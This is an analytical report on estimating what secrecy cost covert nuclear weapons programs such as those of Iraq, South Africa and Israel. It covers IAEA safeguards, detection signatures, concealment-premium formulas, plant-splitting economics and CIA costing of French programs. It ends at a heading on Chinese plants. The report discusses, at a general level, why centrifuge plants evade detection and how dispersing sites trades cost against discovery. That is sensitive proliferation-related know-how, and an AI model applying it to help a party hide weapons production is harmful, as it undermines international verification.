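# Estimating what secrecy cost covert nuclear weapons programs

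## How secret nuclear programs worked and why their cost is studied

A covert nuclear weapons program is a state's effort to build nuclear weapons while hiding the program's existence, size or purpose from inspectors and foreign intelligence. Between China's first test in 1964 and the early 1990s, no country openly announced that it was developing nuclear weapons, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study for the US Congress. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but called it peaceful and denied having a weapons program.

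States had good reasons to hide their nuclear weapons programs. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, commits every member except the five recognized nuclear powers to forgo nuclear weapons, and a member caught cheating risks isolation and the loss of trade and technology. Discovery can also lead a rival to attack, whether or not the state belongs to the treaty. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 because it suspected the reactor was meant for weapons. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, use political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between hiding, hedging and sprinting. A state that hides hopes to finish its arsenal before revealing it, one that hedges builds up civilian nuclear skills but puts off the decision to make a weapon, and one that sprints openly builds a bomb as fast as it can. Secrecy takes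 money, staff and time, but the amounts are hard to establish because a government that hides its plants usually hides its accounts too.

### Two routes to bomb material

The core of a nuclear weapon is made of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a state has to produce whichever it uses. Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238, with only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually to more than 80 percent for weapons. To make plutonium, a state irradiates uranium in a reactor, which turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, and then chemically extracts the plutonium from the spent fuel. The chemistry of this last step, called reprocessing, is well understood, but the fuel is so radioactive that workers need shielding and remote handling.

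Most of the cost of a nuclear weapons program goes to making the fissile material. The Office of Technology Assessment, adapting a 1984 study by Stephen Meyer, itemized the costs of a small plutonium program run openly and put the total at $120–300 million in 1992 dollars. About four-fifths of that pays for the mine, the fuel plants, the reactor and the reprocessing plant. Designing and building the first weapons takes the remaining $20–65 million. Weapon research at Los Alamos took only about 4 percent of the $1.9 billion spent on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program. Weapon design is also harder to observe than material production, and a state can start on it well before it has any material, as Iraq did. Inspectors and intelligence services have therefore concentrated on the material plants, and any estimate of what secrecy cost has to start with them too.

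In a uranium program, the enrichment method largely determines how visible the plant will be. All five recognized nuclear powers used gaseous diffusion, which requires enormous buildings and a great deal of electricity. The calutron, which the Manhattan Project also used, separates isotopes with large magnets, and the gas centrifuge separates them by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Inspectors count 20 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium as somewhat less than one bomb's worth. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, producing roughly that much in a year would take 10 to 15 megawatts with calutrons and 50 to 100 kilowatts with centrifuges.

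Centrifuge plants are easier to hide than diffusion or calutron plants, but exporting countries tightly controlled centrifuge parts, and Pakistan started with designs stolen from a Dutch plant. Much of the equipment for calutrons had ordinary industrial uses and escaped those controls. A state that could not get centrifuges could therefore end up building a more conspicuous plant. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), an assessment by a committee of American scientists, considered it highly unlikely that a state seeking secrecy would choose diffusion or calutrons unless it could not obtain centrifuges.

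The table lists costs from the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1992 dollars, alongside what that office and the National Research Council reported about size and visibility.

| Plant | Yearly output | Cost | Size or power | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small reactor and reprocessing plant | Plutonium for at least one bomb | $35–100 million for the reactor, $12–36 million for reprocessing | 30 megawatts of heat | Infrared sensors should find a slightly larger reactor (40–50 megawatts) above ground and away from heavy industry |
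| Large reactor | Plutonium for 10–20 bombs | $400 million–1 billion | 400 megawatts of heat | Very hard to hide |
| Calutron plant | About 15 kg of highly enriched uranium | At least $200 million | 10–15 megawatts for a slightly larger output | Heat may show from above at about ten bombs' worth a year |
| Centrifuge plant | 300 kg of highly enriched uranium | $100–500 million, without research | About 10,000 square meters and 300 kilowatts for a slightly smaller output | Resembles a large commercial building |

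The enrichment costs are much less certain than the reactor costs, because most published figures come from very large commercial plants, which are cheaper per unit of capacity. A country's experience affects the cost as much as the plant's size does. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a country that already knew how to make and run centrifuges might add capacity for 30 kilograms a year for only $2–5 million. It said that doing so at a secret site could raise the figure "substantially", but not by how much.

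### What inspectors checked before and after 1991

Safeguards are the accounting, surveillance and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check nuclear material. Treaty members without nuclear weapons must declare all such material and accept inspection of it, mostly under agreements that follow a 1972 model text, INFCIRC/153. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020), a history from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, describes work similar to auditing. Inspectors compared a plant's records with what they could count, weigh and sample, and used seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. They aimed to detect the loss of one "significant quantity", meaning 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and to do so within a month if the material was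 in separated form.

This was a reasonable defense against a state that siphoned material out of a declared plant, but a state could also build a second, entirely undeclared chain of plants that never exchanged material with the first. IAEA officials recognized this possibility in the 1970s and decided they could do little about it. According to NTI, they believed inspectors had no means of detecting such a program, and that governments would never accept "a kind of international police organization" searching their territory. They expected national intelligence services to raise the alarm.

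The IAEA had more legal authority than it used. Its model safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use, declared or not, and allows special inspections at undeclared places after consultation with the state. Yet Americans who had recently worked as IAEA inspectors said publicly that they could examine only what Iraq had declared. According to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years*, this reading contradicted the clear language of the agreement. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that by late 1993 the agency had never inspected an undeclared site outside Iraq. North Korea had refused the first such request earlier that year.

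After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq found a large program that earlier visits had missed, although some of the secret work had shared a site with facilities under inspection. Between 1991 and 1993, the IAEA's governing bodies reaffirmed that inspectors must verify that a state's declaration is complete as well as correct, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. The IAEA's staff then began a reform effort called Programme 93+2, which led to the model Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept the protocol give inspectors wider access and let them take environmental samples. At the end of 2020, 131 countries applied both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 72 of them, according to Hiroshima for Peace's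 *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. It was still evaluating whether the other 59 had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

These changes limit how well cost figures from one period apply to another. Before 1991 a state could keep inspectors away from a plant by leaving it off the declaration, so it mainly had to hide the plant from foreign intelligence services and foreign suppliers. A state that has accepted the Additional Protocol would probably have to spend more to hide the same plant.

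### What gives a hidden plant away

Analysts call an observable trace of an activity a signature. Power use, heat, construction, emissions, purchases and the people involved all leave signatures.

Heat is especially hard to suppress. A reactor that makes plutonium for ten bombs a year gives off about 250 megawatts, which the National Research Council compared to the heat output of a small city. Its committee judged it practically impossible to disguise plutonium production. Twelve years earlier, the Office of Technology Assessment had been less categorical, suggesting that a state might build its reactor underground and try to mask the heat, at considerable expense. If the later judgment is right, a state cannot hide a reactor however much it spends, so the cost of secrecy is the cost of taking the uranium route instead.

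Uranium enrichment is also harder to detect from its emissions than plutonium reprocessing. Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is very hard to trap, whereas a centrifuge plant large enough for one bomb a year might release a gram of enriched uranium annually, or as little as a hundredth of that. In 1999 an IAEA expert group modeled a network of 26 air-sampling stations in part of the Middle East. The National Research Council reports that the network would probably have detected a small reprocessing plant in 85 percent of the area most capable of supporting one, but a centrifuge plant in only 2 percent. According to *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), nobody had by then deployed a robust detection system of this kind, partly because of high cost, the limits of detectors and the availability of simple countermeasures.

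Other signatures are ambiguous. Orders for special steel, large magnets or high-voltage equipment can point to enrichment, but civilian industry buys many of the same goods. Unexplained guards around a factory may also have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. People are often a better source of evidence. The National Research Council estimated that even a state with experience of nuclear weapons would need at least several hundred workers for a completely clandestine program. A single defector could expose it. A government can limit what each worker knows and mislead its staff about what they are making, but it can never be certain of their loyalty.

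The same committee reviewed the American intelligence record and found that in every known case the United States had learned of a weapons effort well before the state had a working device. The finding is encouraging for inspectors, but a program that nobody discovered would not appear in the record. The committee also counted a program as detected once outsiders knew it existed, even if they misjudged its size.

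### Hiding existence, size or purpose

South Africa hid the existence of its weapons. It built six bombs in the 1980s, dismantled them, and acknowledged them only in March 1993, although other governments had long been suspicious. Iraq hid the size of its program better than its existence. Foreign governments had distrusted its nuclear work since the late 1970s, but only the inspections after the Gulf War revealed the program's full extent. Israel hid the purpose of its reactor at Dimona. The United States photographed the site under construction in the late 1950s and knew by the early 1960s that it held a reactor. American scientists then visited about once a year until 1969, but Israel kept them out of most of the key areas.

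A program may combine these forms of secrecy. Iraq gave its weapons program the code name Petrochemical Complex 3, according to NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Facilities*, and bought equipment through civilian state enterprises that acted as fronts. The forms presumably differ in cost. A government that hides only a facility's purpose can build it in plain sight and spend on cover stories and restricted access, while one that hides the facility's existence has to deal with every detectable sign of it, starting with the construction site.

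### Who wants to know what secrecy cost

Iraq spent an estimated $5–10 billion on its secret nuclear program before 1991, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), and employed thousands of people without producing a weapon. How much of that spending was due to secrecy, and how much to ambition, inexperience, embargoes or poor management?

Intelligence analysts study what secrecy cost because they have to judge whether expense deters governments from building nuclear weapons. If secrecy makes a program many times more expensive, fewer governments can afford one. The United Nations published a study of the cost of nuclear weapons in 1968, and the US Energy Research and Development Administration published another in 1976. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that few countries of concern could match what Iraq had spent, though Iran probably could. But it was wary of treating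 money as the main obstacle, and argued that in the long term more depends on whether a government believes nuclear weapons would serve its security.

Treaty designers want to know whether inspection makes cheating expensive. Under the 1972 model agreement, inspection is meant to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection", but it may also deter by raising costs, since a state that cannot safely take material from its declared plants has to duplicate them in secret. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that one such duplicate, a hidden plant for converting uranium concentrate into a form suitable for enrichment or reactor fuel, would add expense and effort but present no particular roadblock. If every step in the production chain were like that, inspection would deter mostly through the risk of detection. But if the extra costs add up across the whole chain, inspection can discourage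 a state even when inspectors never find a hidden site. Researchers who study possible limits on artificial intelligence ask the same question about the cost of hiding a large training run.

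## What counts as a cost of concealment

The estimate of $5–10 billion for Iraq covers a whole program. To find the share due to secrecy, an analyst has to work out what Iraq would have spent on the same program if it had not needed to hide it. That imagined program is the open counterfactual. The concealment premium is the extra cost of the hidden program, expressed as a fraction of the open one:

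premium = (covert cost ÷ open cost) − 1

If a state spends $300 million on a hidden plant and would have spent $200 million on an open one, the premium is the extra $100 million divided by $200 million, or 50 percent. The same formula works for labor, measured in years of work. The result is meaningful only if the two programs have the same output, finish on the same date and are equally likely to succeed.

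### Why output, date and chance of success must match

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) estimated that the cheapest open route to one bomb a year would cost about $200 million, and that a larger clandestine program could cost 10 to 50 times more. That range is a cost multiplier, meaning a program's total cost divided by the cost of a chosen baseline, whatever caused the difference. Much of the difference here could come from the hidden program's larger size. By a common engineering rule, a plant with ten times the output costs about five times as much, so a hidden program for ten bombs a year would show a multiplier of about five even if secrecy had cost nothing. The multiplier can also understate the cost of secrecy. A state that builds a tiny plant in order to hide it may spend less in total than an open program would, while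 paying far more per bomb.

The completion date matters because hiding a program slows it down. Perlego's summary of Vipin Narang's 2022 book *Seeking the Bomb* describes hiders such as Iraq and Syria as putting secrecy ahead of speed. Suppose a hidden program and an open one both cost $500 million, but the hidden one takes five years longer. The formula gives a premium of zero, even though secrecy delayed the program by five years. An analyst can report the delay separately or estimate what it would have cost to speed up the hidden program.

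Hurrying would have made a covert program harder to hide. The National Research Council expected an advanced state with a large budget and no tight deadline to keep a plant's emissions very low, but thought that even an experienced state might do much worse in a crash program. The Manhattan Project is a poor baseline for estimating the cost of secrecy because it spent heavily on speed, so a slow hidden program could look cheap beside it.

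The chance of success affects what a state pays, on average, for each program that works. Take two programs that cost $400 million each. The open one succeeds 80 percent of the time and the hidden one 40 percent. Dividing cost by the chance of success gives $500 million per success for the open program and $1 billion for the hidden one. The budgets are identical, yet the premium is 100 percent. In general:

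adjusted premium = (covert cost ÷ covert chance of success) ÷ (open cost ÷ open chance of success) − 1

The adjustment for a lower chance of success assumes that a failed program loses its whole budget and that the state could try again. A program exposed in its second year loses much less, and a government that gets only one attempt may care little about averages. The adjustment should include only the reduction caused by secrecy, because an inexperienced state might have failed in the open as well.

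No one has good numbers for the chances of a covert program being caught. In the MIT news office's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, Narang says hiding is very risky because "most get caught along the way", and names Libya, Iraq and Syria, but three cases are too few to establish a rate.

### The forms the cost takes

Budgets label very little of the premium as spending on secrecy. The US Joint Security Commission's 1994 report, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) keeps online, depicted the cost of secrecy in American defense contracts as an iceberg. The visible part was direct costs, such as labor, equipment and facilities, and shared overheads, such as guards who cover several programs. The hidden part was inefficiency and lost opportunities, which the commission described as comparatively large and difficult to quantify. The commission was studying contractors who kept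 proper accounts, so an analyst can expect to miss even more in a foreign program with closed books.

Lost economies of scale are the easiest cost of concealment to calculate. A state that spreads its work over several small sites, or builds the same plant twice so that the program can survive if one is discovered, gives up the savings of a single large plant. It also has to duplicate roads, power connections, workshops and guards.

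A state may also choose a less efficient technology because fewer people are watching for it. Much calutron equipment fell outside export controls, so a government that feared exposure through a centrifuge order might build a calutron plant instead, even though it would use much more power. The purchases would attract less notice, but the finished plant would attract more.

Buying through intermediaries adds a markup, which varied considerably between programs. Cover activities also cost money. If a state runs a real factory to explain the trucks and power lines at a secret site, the cost of the cover is the factory's net loss.

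Compartmenting staff, so that each group knows only its own task, causes repeated work and leaves mistakes uncorrected because the people who could spot them never see them. These losses occur only in the secret part of a program. South Africa's secret weapons work reportedly employed about 1,000 people in all and never more than 300 at once, according to the National Research Council. Thousands more probably worked in non-secret uranium mining, conversion and enrichment, so applying a secrecy markup to the whole workforce would overstate the cost of concealment.

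Delay costs a program money, in addition to the years it loses. While a program waits for a shipment to arrive through a third country, it still has to pay its engineers and keep its buildings running.

Secrecy can also save money, and the premium should be net of those savings. The United States assembles nuclear weapons in special cells designed to contain an accidental explosion. The National Research Council pointed out that a state willing to accept more danger to its workers and a higher risk of theft could assemble them in almost any large building. The saving reduces the premium only if the state would have met the higher standard in an open program.

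### What it costs to split a plant

Suppose a plant with output *Q* costs *k* × *Q*^*n*, where *k* and *n* are constants. When *n* is below 1, doubling the output less than doubles the cost, so large plants are cheaper per unit of output. Replacing one plant with *m* equal plants that each produce *Q*/*m* brings the total cost to *m* × *k* × (*Q*/*m*)^*n*, which simplifies to *k* × *Q*^*n* × *m*^(1−*n*). Splitting therefore multiplies the cost by *m*^(1−*n*). With four plants and *n* = 0.7, that is 4^0.3, or about 1.5.

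The result depends heavily on *n*. Engineers often use 0.6 for chemical plants, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Advanced Fuel Cycle Cost Basis Report* (2023), which reviewed the evidence for nuclear facilities. Course notes from Ankara University give an average of 0.6 to 0.7 for many kinds of process plant. Seoul National University's *Estimation of Capital Costs* gives a range of 0.5 to 0.85 and rates the method as accurate to within 25 to 50 percent. A value of 0.7 is thus a fair default, but the 50 percent premium it gives for four plants is no larger than the method's possible error.

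The value of *n* depends on how a plant expands. It is low when engineers can install a bigger tank, because a tank's capacity rises faster than the amount of metal in its walls, and close to 1 when they have to add another production line beside the first. Idaho National Laboratory reports values across this range. The table shows what each value would mean for a state that splits one plant into several.

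| Value of *n* | Where it comes from | Cost of two plants | Cost of four plants | Cost of ten plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Very small reprocessing plants | 1.87 | 3.48 | 7.94 |
| 0.6 | Typical chemical plants | 1.32 | 1.74 | 2.51 |
| 0.7 | Upper end of the average for process plants | 1.23 | 1.52 | 2.00 |
| 0.85 | Scaling up a Chinese pilot reprocessing plant | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.41 |
| 0.93 | Aluminum refineries, which grow by adding lines | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.17 |

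*Costs are multiples of the cost of a single plant with the same total output.*

Reprocessing plants for a small arsenal belong near the top of the table. Making one bomb's worth of plutonium means processing about 8 tonnes of uranium fuel, by the National Research Council's figures, whereas commercial plants handle hundreds or thousands of tonnes a year. *Effect of scale on capital costs of nuclear fuel reprocessing* (Spencer, Del Cul and Collins, 2003) reports that the cost per unit of capacity changed dramatically with size once a plant fell below 1,000 tonnes a year. Some equipment has a minimum workable size. Idaho National Laboratory cites designers who found that an electrochemical plant planned for about 21 tonnes a year could handle 70 with very little extra investment. Splitting such a plant into four would therefore cost a state nearly four times as much.

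Centrifuge plants are probably among the cheapest to split into smaller sites. Making ten bombs' worth of uranium a year takes about 10,000 centrifuges, whether they are in one plant or four, but the state would have to duplicate the buildings, the equipment that feeds and collects the gas, and the guards. In a working-paper version of *Market Power in Uranium Enrichment*, economist Geoffrey Rothwell wrote that strong economies of scale in gaseous diffusion had kept states without nuclear weapons from considering enrichment, while centrifuges were competitive at much smaller sizes. In the published version, Rothwell (2009) found that the four firms dominating the market still benefited from economies of scale. No source gives *n* for a small centrifuge plant. If it resembles the figure for aluminum refineries, splitting one plant into four would add about 10 percent to the construction cost,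 and the technology that is easiest to hide would also be the cheapest to disperse.

The evidence on how reactor costs scale with size is contradictory. Idaho National Laboratory lists several studies in which larger power reactors cost more per unit of capacity and at least one in which they cost much less, and it advises caution. The Office of Technology Assessment's prices for plutonium reactors rise roughly tenfold as heat output rises about thirteenfold, which implies a scaling exponent *n* of about 0.9.

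Builders also learn from building the same plant repeatedly. Weber and Snowden-Swan, in *The economics of numbering up a chemical process enterprise* (2019), describe how unit costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time the number of units doubles. For plants built on site, the fall is no more than about 10 percent. A survey of more than 40 chemical processes found an average nearer 20 percent, but that included experience in running plants as well as building them. For four plants at *n* = 0.7, a 10 percent fall would cut the premium from 52 percent to about 35 percent, and a 20 percent fall would cut it to about 19 percent. A secret program would probably save less than this if it kept the four construction teams apart.

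Operating costs have the opposite effect. Idaho National Laboratory notes that the number of operators may depend on the number of production lines, while security staffing may change little with a plant's size. Four small sites could therefore need almost four times as many guards as one large site. An estimate based only on construction costs omits this expense.

### Why hiding limits the size of a plant

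A state would accept the cost of splitting an activity because a large activity is harder to hide than a small one. A National Research Council committee tried to estimate how much could go unnoticed. Its numerical limits apply to existing stocks of bomb material and depend on bookkeeping errors. The committee thought that even thorough audits would leave an uncertainty of at least 2 percent for plutonium and 4 percent for highly enriched uranium, but a state could not safely hide that much. In the committee's example, auditors estimate a stock of 100 tonnes to within 2 tonnes. A state that hid 0.4 tonnes, a fifth of the uncertainty, would escape statistical detection 94 percent of the time, but its chances would fall sharply if it hid much more.

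On this basis the committee judged that Russia and the United States could each hide enough material for several hundred weapons, and Britain, France and China enough for one or two dozen. Pakistan, Israel and India could hide enough for one or two at most. A state with no existing stock of material has no bookkeeping error to exploit, so it has to hide production.

The committee gave no equivalent limit for production. It considered it very unlikely that any state, even Russia, could run a complete covert production program without being discovered over time, provided that the state had agreed to make detailed declarations. Its figure for reactor heat works out at about 25 megawatts for each bomb's worth of plutonium a year, which suggests how the risk of discovery grows with output. Infrared sensors should detect a reactor of 40 to 50 megawatts, and a reactor below that range would make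 fewer than two bombs' worth a year. A state that wanted ten a year would need at least five such reactors and might not be able to hide them.

The limit on a centrifuge plant is looser, because the building looks ordinary. But a plant for ten bombs a year needs 40 to 80 tonnes of natural uranium annually. Splitting the plant doesn't reduce the amount of uranium needed, and it probably increases the number of people who know about the plant.

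Splitting also gives investigators more sites to find. Suppose a single large plant has a 50 percent chance of discovery, and finding any one site would expose the whole program. If the chances of finding each site are independent, four small sites are safer only if each has less than a 16 percent chance of discovery. When no arrangement of sites can match the open program's chance of success, the premium has no finite value, because the state cannot buy the same result in secret at any price. It has to settle for less output, a later date or a greater risk of failure.

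### Costs that secrecy did not cause

A cost belongs in the premium if the state would not have paid it without the need to hide, with everything else about the state unchanged. By this test, the cost of an embargo is separate, because openness will not lower the price of centrifuge parts if foreign suppliers already know the government's intentions and refuse to sell. Smugglers may both get around the refusal and disguise the buyer, but only the price of the disguise belongs in the premium. The extra cost of choosing calutrons counts if the state avoided centrifuges because an order might expose it, but not if no one would have filled the order.

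Inexperience would also have cost an open program money. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that much detailed knowledge of weapon design remains secret and that a newcomer can reconstruct it only with time and money. It thought that a few experienced people could save a program a great deal by steering it away from designs that would not work. Secrecy can add to this cost if a government is afraid to recruit such people.

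Mismanagement is harder to separate because secrecy can cause it. Narang said in an interview that "hiding weapons programs force inefficiencies into the process", according to IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017), but he did not say how large those inefficiencies were. If managers ordered the wrong equipment because they were not allowed to consult the engineers who would use it, the waste belongs in the premium. It does not belong there if they ordered the equipment because the seller was related to a minister, since that waste would have happened without secrecy. Outsiders can rarely tell which explanation is right, so an analyst who knows only the amount of waste should give a range for the premium.

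Counting the cost of ambition as a cost of secrecy causes the largest errors, because ambition changes what a program produces. The Office of Technology Assessment listed several reasons why Iraq had spent 10 to 20 times the cost of a minimal program: it pursued several enrichment methods, built complex and sometimes redundant facilities, kept the program secret, and aimed for a fairly substantial arsenal. The office did not divide the total among these reasons, and attributing the whole excess to secrecy ignores the others.

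Exposure penalties are losses that follow discovery. The National Research Council recounts that the United States cut off economic and military aid to Pakistan in 1977 and again in 1979, after Pakistan stole centrifuge technology. Pakistan lost that aid because it was caught; the loss was not money spent on hiding. A government that expects to lose $2 billion if it is caught could reasonably spend up to $200 million to cut the chance of discovery by ten percentage points, so the penalty helps explain why a state pays a premium for secrecy. Adding the penalty to the premium, however, would measure the cost of the whole decision to seek a bomb in secret, not just the cost of concealment.

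The distinction is harder to apply when the penalty is an air strike. When Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, Syria lost the money it had spent on the reactor. An analyst who has divided the program's cost by its lower chance of success has already counted that loss, so adding the reactor's cost as a penalty would count it twice.

### Sites with more than one purpose

Burying a plant can hide it from satellites and protect it from bombs. Iran's leaders appear to have concluded that to get a bomb they had to go underground "both literally and metaphorically", in the words of the Carnegie Endowment (2014). Suppose a plant costs $100 million on the surface, $130 million at a depth that hides it and $180 million at a depth that also resists bombing. A state that fears no attack and would otherwise have built openly on the surface pays a concealment premium of $30 million to hide the plant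 at the shallower depth. A state that would have buried even a declared plant at the greater depth pays no premium beyond any extra spent on disguising the excavation.

The premium is defined against an open counterfactual in which the state has the same enemies but no need to hide, and in principle this determines how much of the $80 million to count. Dividing the cost by order doesn't, because the split depends on which purpose comes first. An analyst who starts with hiding would assign it $30 million and protection the other $50 million, but one who starts with protection would assign it the full $80 million and hiding nothing. In practice an analyst has to judge how deep the state would have dug if it had not needed to hide, and may be able to say only that the premium lies between zero and $30 million.

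A second plant is similarly hard to classify. It is protection if it is a reserve in case bombers destroy the first, but a cost of concealment if it is a reserve in case inspectors find the first and close it. If its only purpose is to draw attention away from the real site, its whole cost belongs in the premium. If it is both a bombing reserve and a decoy, only the spending that a simple reserve would not have needed counts, such as dummy traffic or lights in empty halls. The same question arises for Iraq's duplicate enrichment plant, where the answer affects a much larger sum.

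Whether a doubtful item counts as a cost of concealment depends on why the builders included it, and the finished building may reveal little about their reasons. Planning papers and interviews can help, particularly if they record the alternatives that officials rejected. Without such evidence, it is more honest to calculate the premium both with and without the doubtful item.

### When an open program was impossible

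A more basic objection to the definition is that a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no open program to compare with the covert one, because a member that announced a weapons program would probably not have been allowed to finish it. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that even a plant for making bomb material could bring considerable pressure from rivals and other governments once they learned of it.

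Narang's work supports the critic. In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017), he added sheltered pursuit, in which a powerful ally tolerates the program, to hedging, sprinting and hiding. He argued that a state's choice among them affects its likelihood of success. According to a 2024 review in NDU Press, scholars had treated an open sprint as the default. The Arms Control Association's *Seeking the Bomb* explains that, in Narang's account, states sprint when they are large or advanced enough that military or economic pressure cannot stop them. A weak state without a protector has to hide or give up.

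If outsiders would almost certainly have stopped the open program, its chance of success is close to zero and its expected cost per success is enormous. The adjusted premium then approaches minus 100 percent, so hiding the program appears to save nearly all the money.

One reply is to use a state outside the treaty as the baseline. The Office of Technology Assessment's $200 million minimal program is such a baseline, since it was assumed to run openly and without international controls. Real programs fit less well. Perlego lists the Soviet Union, France and China as sprinters, but the National Research Council describes extreme secrecy in the Soviet program and strict secrecy in China. Those governments paid some costs of concealment as well as the cost of speed, so comparing against them would tend to understate the premium. A state outside the treaty can also still come under pressure,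 as Pakistan did when it lost American aid.

Another reply is to compare the hidden plant with a civilian plant of the same size. The treaty permits civilian enrichment and reactors under inspection, and some of these plants have published costs. This comparison leaves out the political reaction to a weapons program and covers only the cost of building and running the same equipment in secret. But experienced companies built most of the civilian plants, so a newcomer's hidden plant will look expensive beside them partly because the newcomer is still learning. Commercial plants are also usually so large that an analyst has to scale their costs down with an uncertain value of *n*. The best comparison would be a civilian plant that the same state had built openly at about the same time.

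The objection holds for a treaty member deciding whether to hide its program, because it gains little from knowing the price of an open program that others would stop. But the premium can still measure the burden that inspectors and foreign intelligence place on a state, because that calculation can assume that nobody would have interfered with the open program. Treaty designers want this second figure. For the plants that make bomb material, a civilian baseline is usually better because it is based on real plants. Weapon design has no civilian equivalent and needs a baseline from outside the treaty, but it costs much less, so an error there affects the total less.

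## How analysts estimate the cost of a program whose accounts are closed

To calculate a concealment premium, an analyst needs to know what the covert program cost, which outsiders usually have to estimate. Alan B. Smith's 1966 article *Costing Nuclear Programs* described how American intelligence made such estimates at the time. The CIA kept the article secret until the 1990s.

Officials wanted these estimates mainly to judge how much a nuclear program burdened a country's economy, but also to compare the size of different countries' programs. Smith thought cost was a poor measure of size and preferred to compare megawatts, quantities of plutonium or numbers of weapons, none of which require currency conversion.

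Analysts using the documentary method add up a country's own budgets, contracts and other records, including any that spies obtain. The total is in local currency, so they can divide it by national income to find the burden on the economy. The method fails when too many records are missing. Analysts using the analog method start from a description of the plants, often based on aerial photographs, and estimate their cost from that of similar plants elsewhere, usually in the United States. The result allows a rough comparison of size but is a poor measure of the burden on a foreign economy, whose engineers may need far more labor and material to build the same plant. Analysts also have to guess what is inside the buildings. When they have some records but not enough, they use a mixed method and fill the gaps by analogy.

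The choice of method affects whether an estimate includes the cost of secrecy. A complete set of accounts would include spending on guards, cover activities and duplicate plants, though probably not under those names. An analog estimate prices each plant as if the state had built it openly, so it leaves out smugglers' markups and most of the waste that secrecy causes. The ratio of a documentary total to an analog total would therefore reflect the secrecy premium, but also every other difference between the two countries, including wages, experience and luck.

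### Adding up French budgets

The documentary method worked best for France. After the first French nuclear test in February 1960, American analysts began collecting the annual reports of the French atomic energy commission (the CEA) and the state electricity company, along with budget laws, parliamentary reports and trade journals. They found that France had spent about 19 billion francs on nuclear work of all kinds from 1946 through 1964, or $3.9 billion at the official exchange rate. The CEA's own funds supplied 52 percent of this and the defense budget 34 percent. The analysts estimated only about 1 percent of the total and added up the rest from published figures.

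Even so, Smith considered the total too low because it omitted most of private industry's investment, as well as nuclear work that the armed forces had paid for from their ordinary operating budgets. For 1960–64 he allowed up to 1 billion francs for this military spending, which included transport, help with weapons tests and the pay of security guards. Guards are an obvious cost of secrecy, yet analysts could not find their pay in the accounts of even the best-documented program Smith examined.

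Budget figures may also be authorizations, payments or forecasts. A parliament may authorize a project years before the government pays for it. In 1964 France authorized 5.7 billion francs of nuclear spending and spent 4.8 billion. An analyst who compares one country's authorizations with another's payments may therefore find a difference that doesn't exist. Forecasts add another source of error. Early in 1963, American analysts projected that France would authorize 7 billion francs in 1965, but by the time Smith wrote, the budget indicated about 5.9 billion in spending.

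French openness also had limits. A Senate committee asked how much plutonium the new plant at La Hague would produce, but officials refused to answer on grounds of secrecy, according to Champleboux (1963) in *Énergie atomique*. The committee also asked what enriched uranium from the plant at Pierrelatte, in southern France, would cost, and the CEA replied that it was too early to know. Without output figures, an analyst can estimate a program's total cost but not its cost per bomb.

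### Separating the bomb from civilian work

American officials wanted to know how much of the 19 billion francs had gone to weapons. About 6.5 billion came from the defense budget. Of the remaining 12.5 billion, analysts could identify 2.5 billion as clearly civilian, mostly for power stations and international projects. The other 10 billion had paid for mines, research centers, reactors and fuel plants that served both civilian and military purposes.

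Analysts divided these joint costs activity by activity, mainly using French data on money and staff, and assigned 6 billion francs to the military. That brought the military total to 12.5 billion francs, about two-thirds of all nuclear spending. Smith acknowledged that the result depended heavily on the assumptions. The military share would be 34 percent if none of the joint costs were assigned to weapons and 87 percent if all of them were. The estimate could therefore vary by a factor of 2.5, even though France had published nearly every figure in the calculation.

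No formula can settle how much of a site's cost was military when it also had civilian uses, as Pierrelatte shows. Its four plants, working in sequence, raised the share of uranium-235 to 2, 6, 25 and then more than 90 percent. Weapons needed all four plants, while industry mostly needed uranium from the first two. In July 1962, when the estimated cost of the site was 4,536 million francs, the CEA said that dropping the last two plants would save little more than 800 million, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral des séances* (1962), the record of a budget debate. The military share is about 18 percent if an analyst counts only the extra cost of reaching weapon grade, but 100 percent if France would not have built any of the site without the bomb. Champleboux doubted that Pierrelatte's uranium could compete as a fuel for power stations, which supports the higher figure.

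Military costs can also appear in civilian accounts. Champleboux reported that the reactors at Marcoule seemed to have supplied all their plutonium to the weapons program. France therefore had to buy plutonium from Britain and the United States for its experimental civilian reactors, including 90 kilograms for one of them at an expected price of 40 million francs.

Joint costs are harder to divide in a covert program because civilian work often serves as its cover. The government has a reason to record military spending as civilian, and perhaps to make a civilian project larger than it would otherwise be. Only the expansion belongs in the concealment premium. To measure it, an analyst would have to know how large the civilian project would have been without the bomb program.

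### Pricing Chinese plants from photographs

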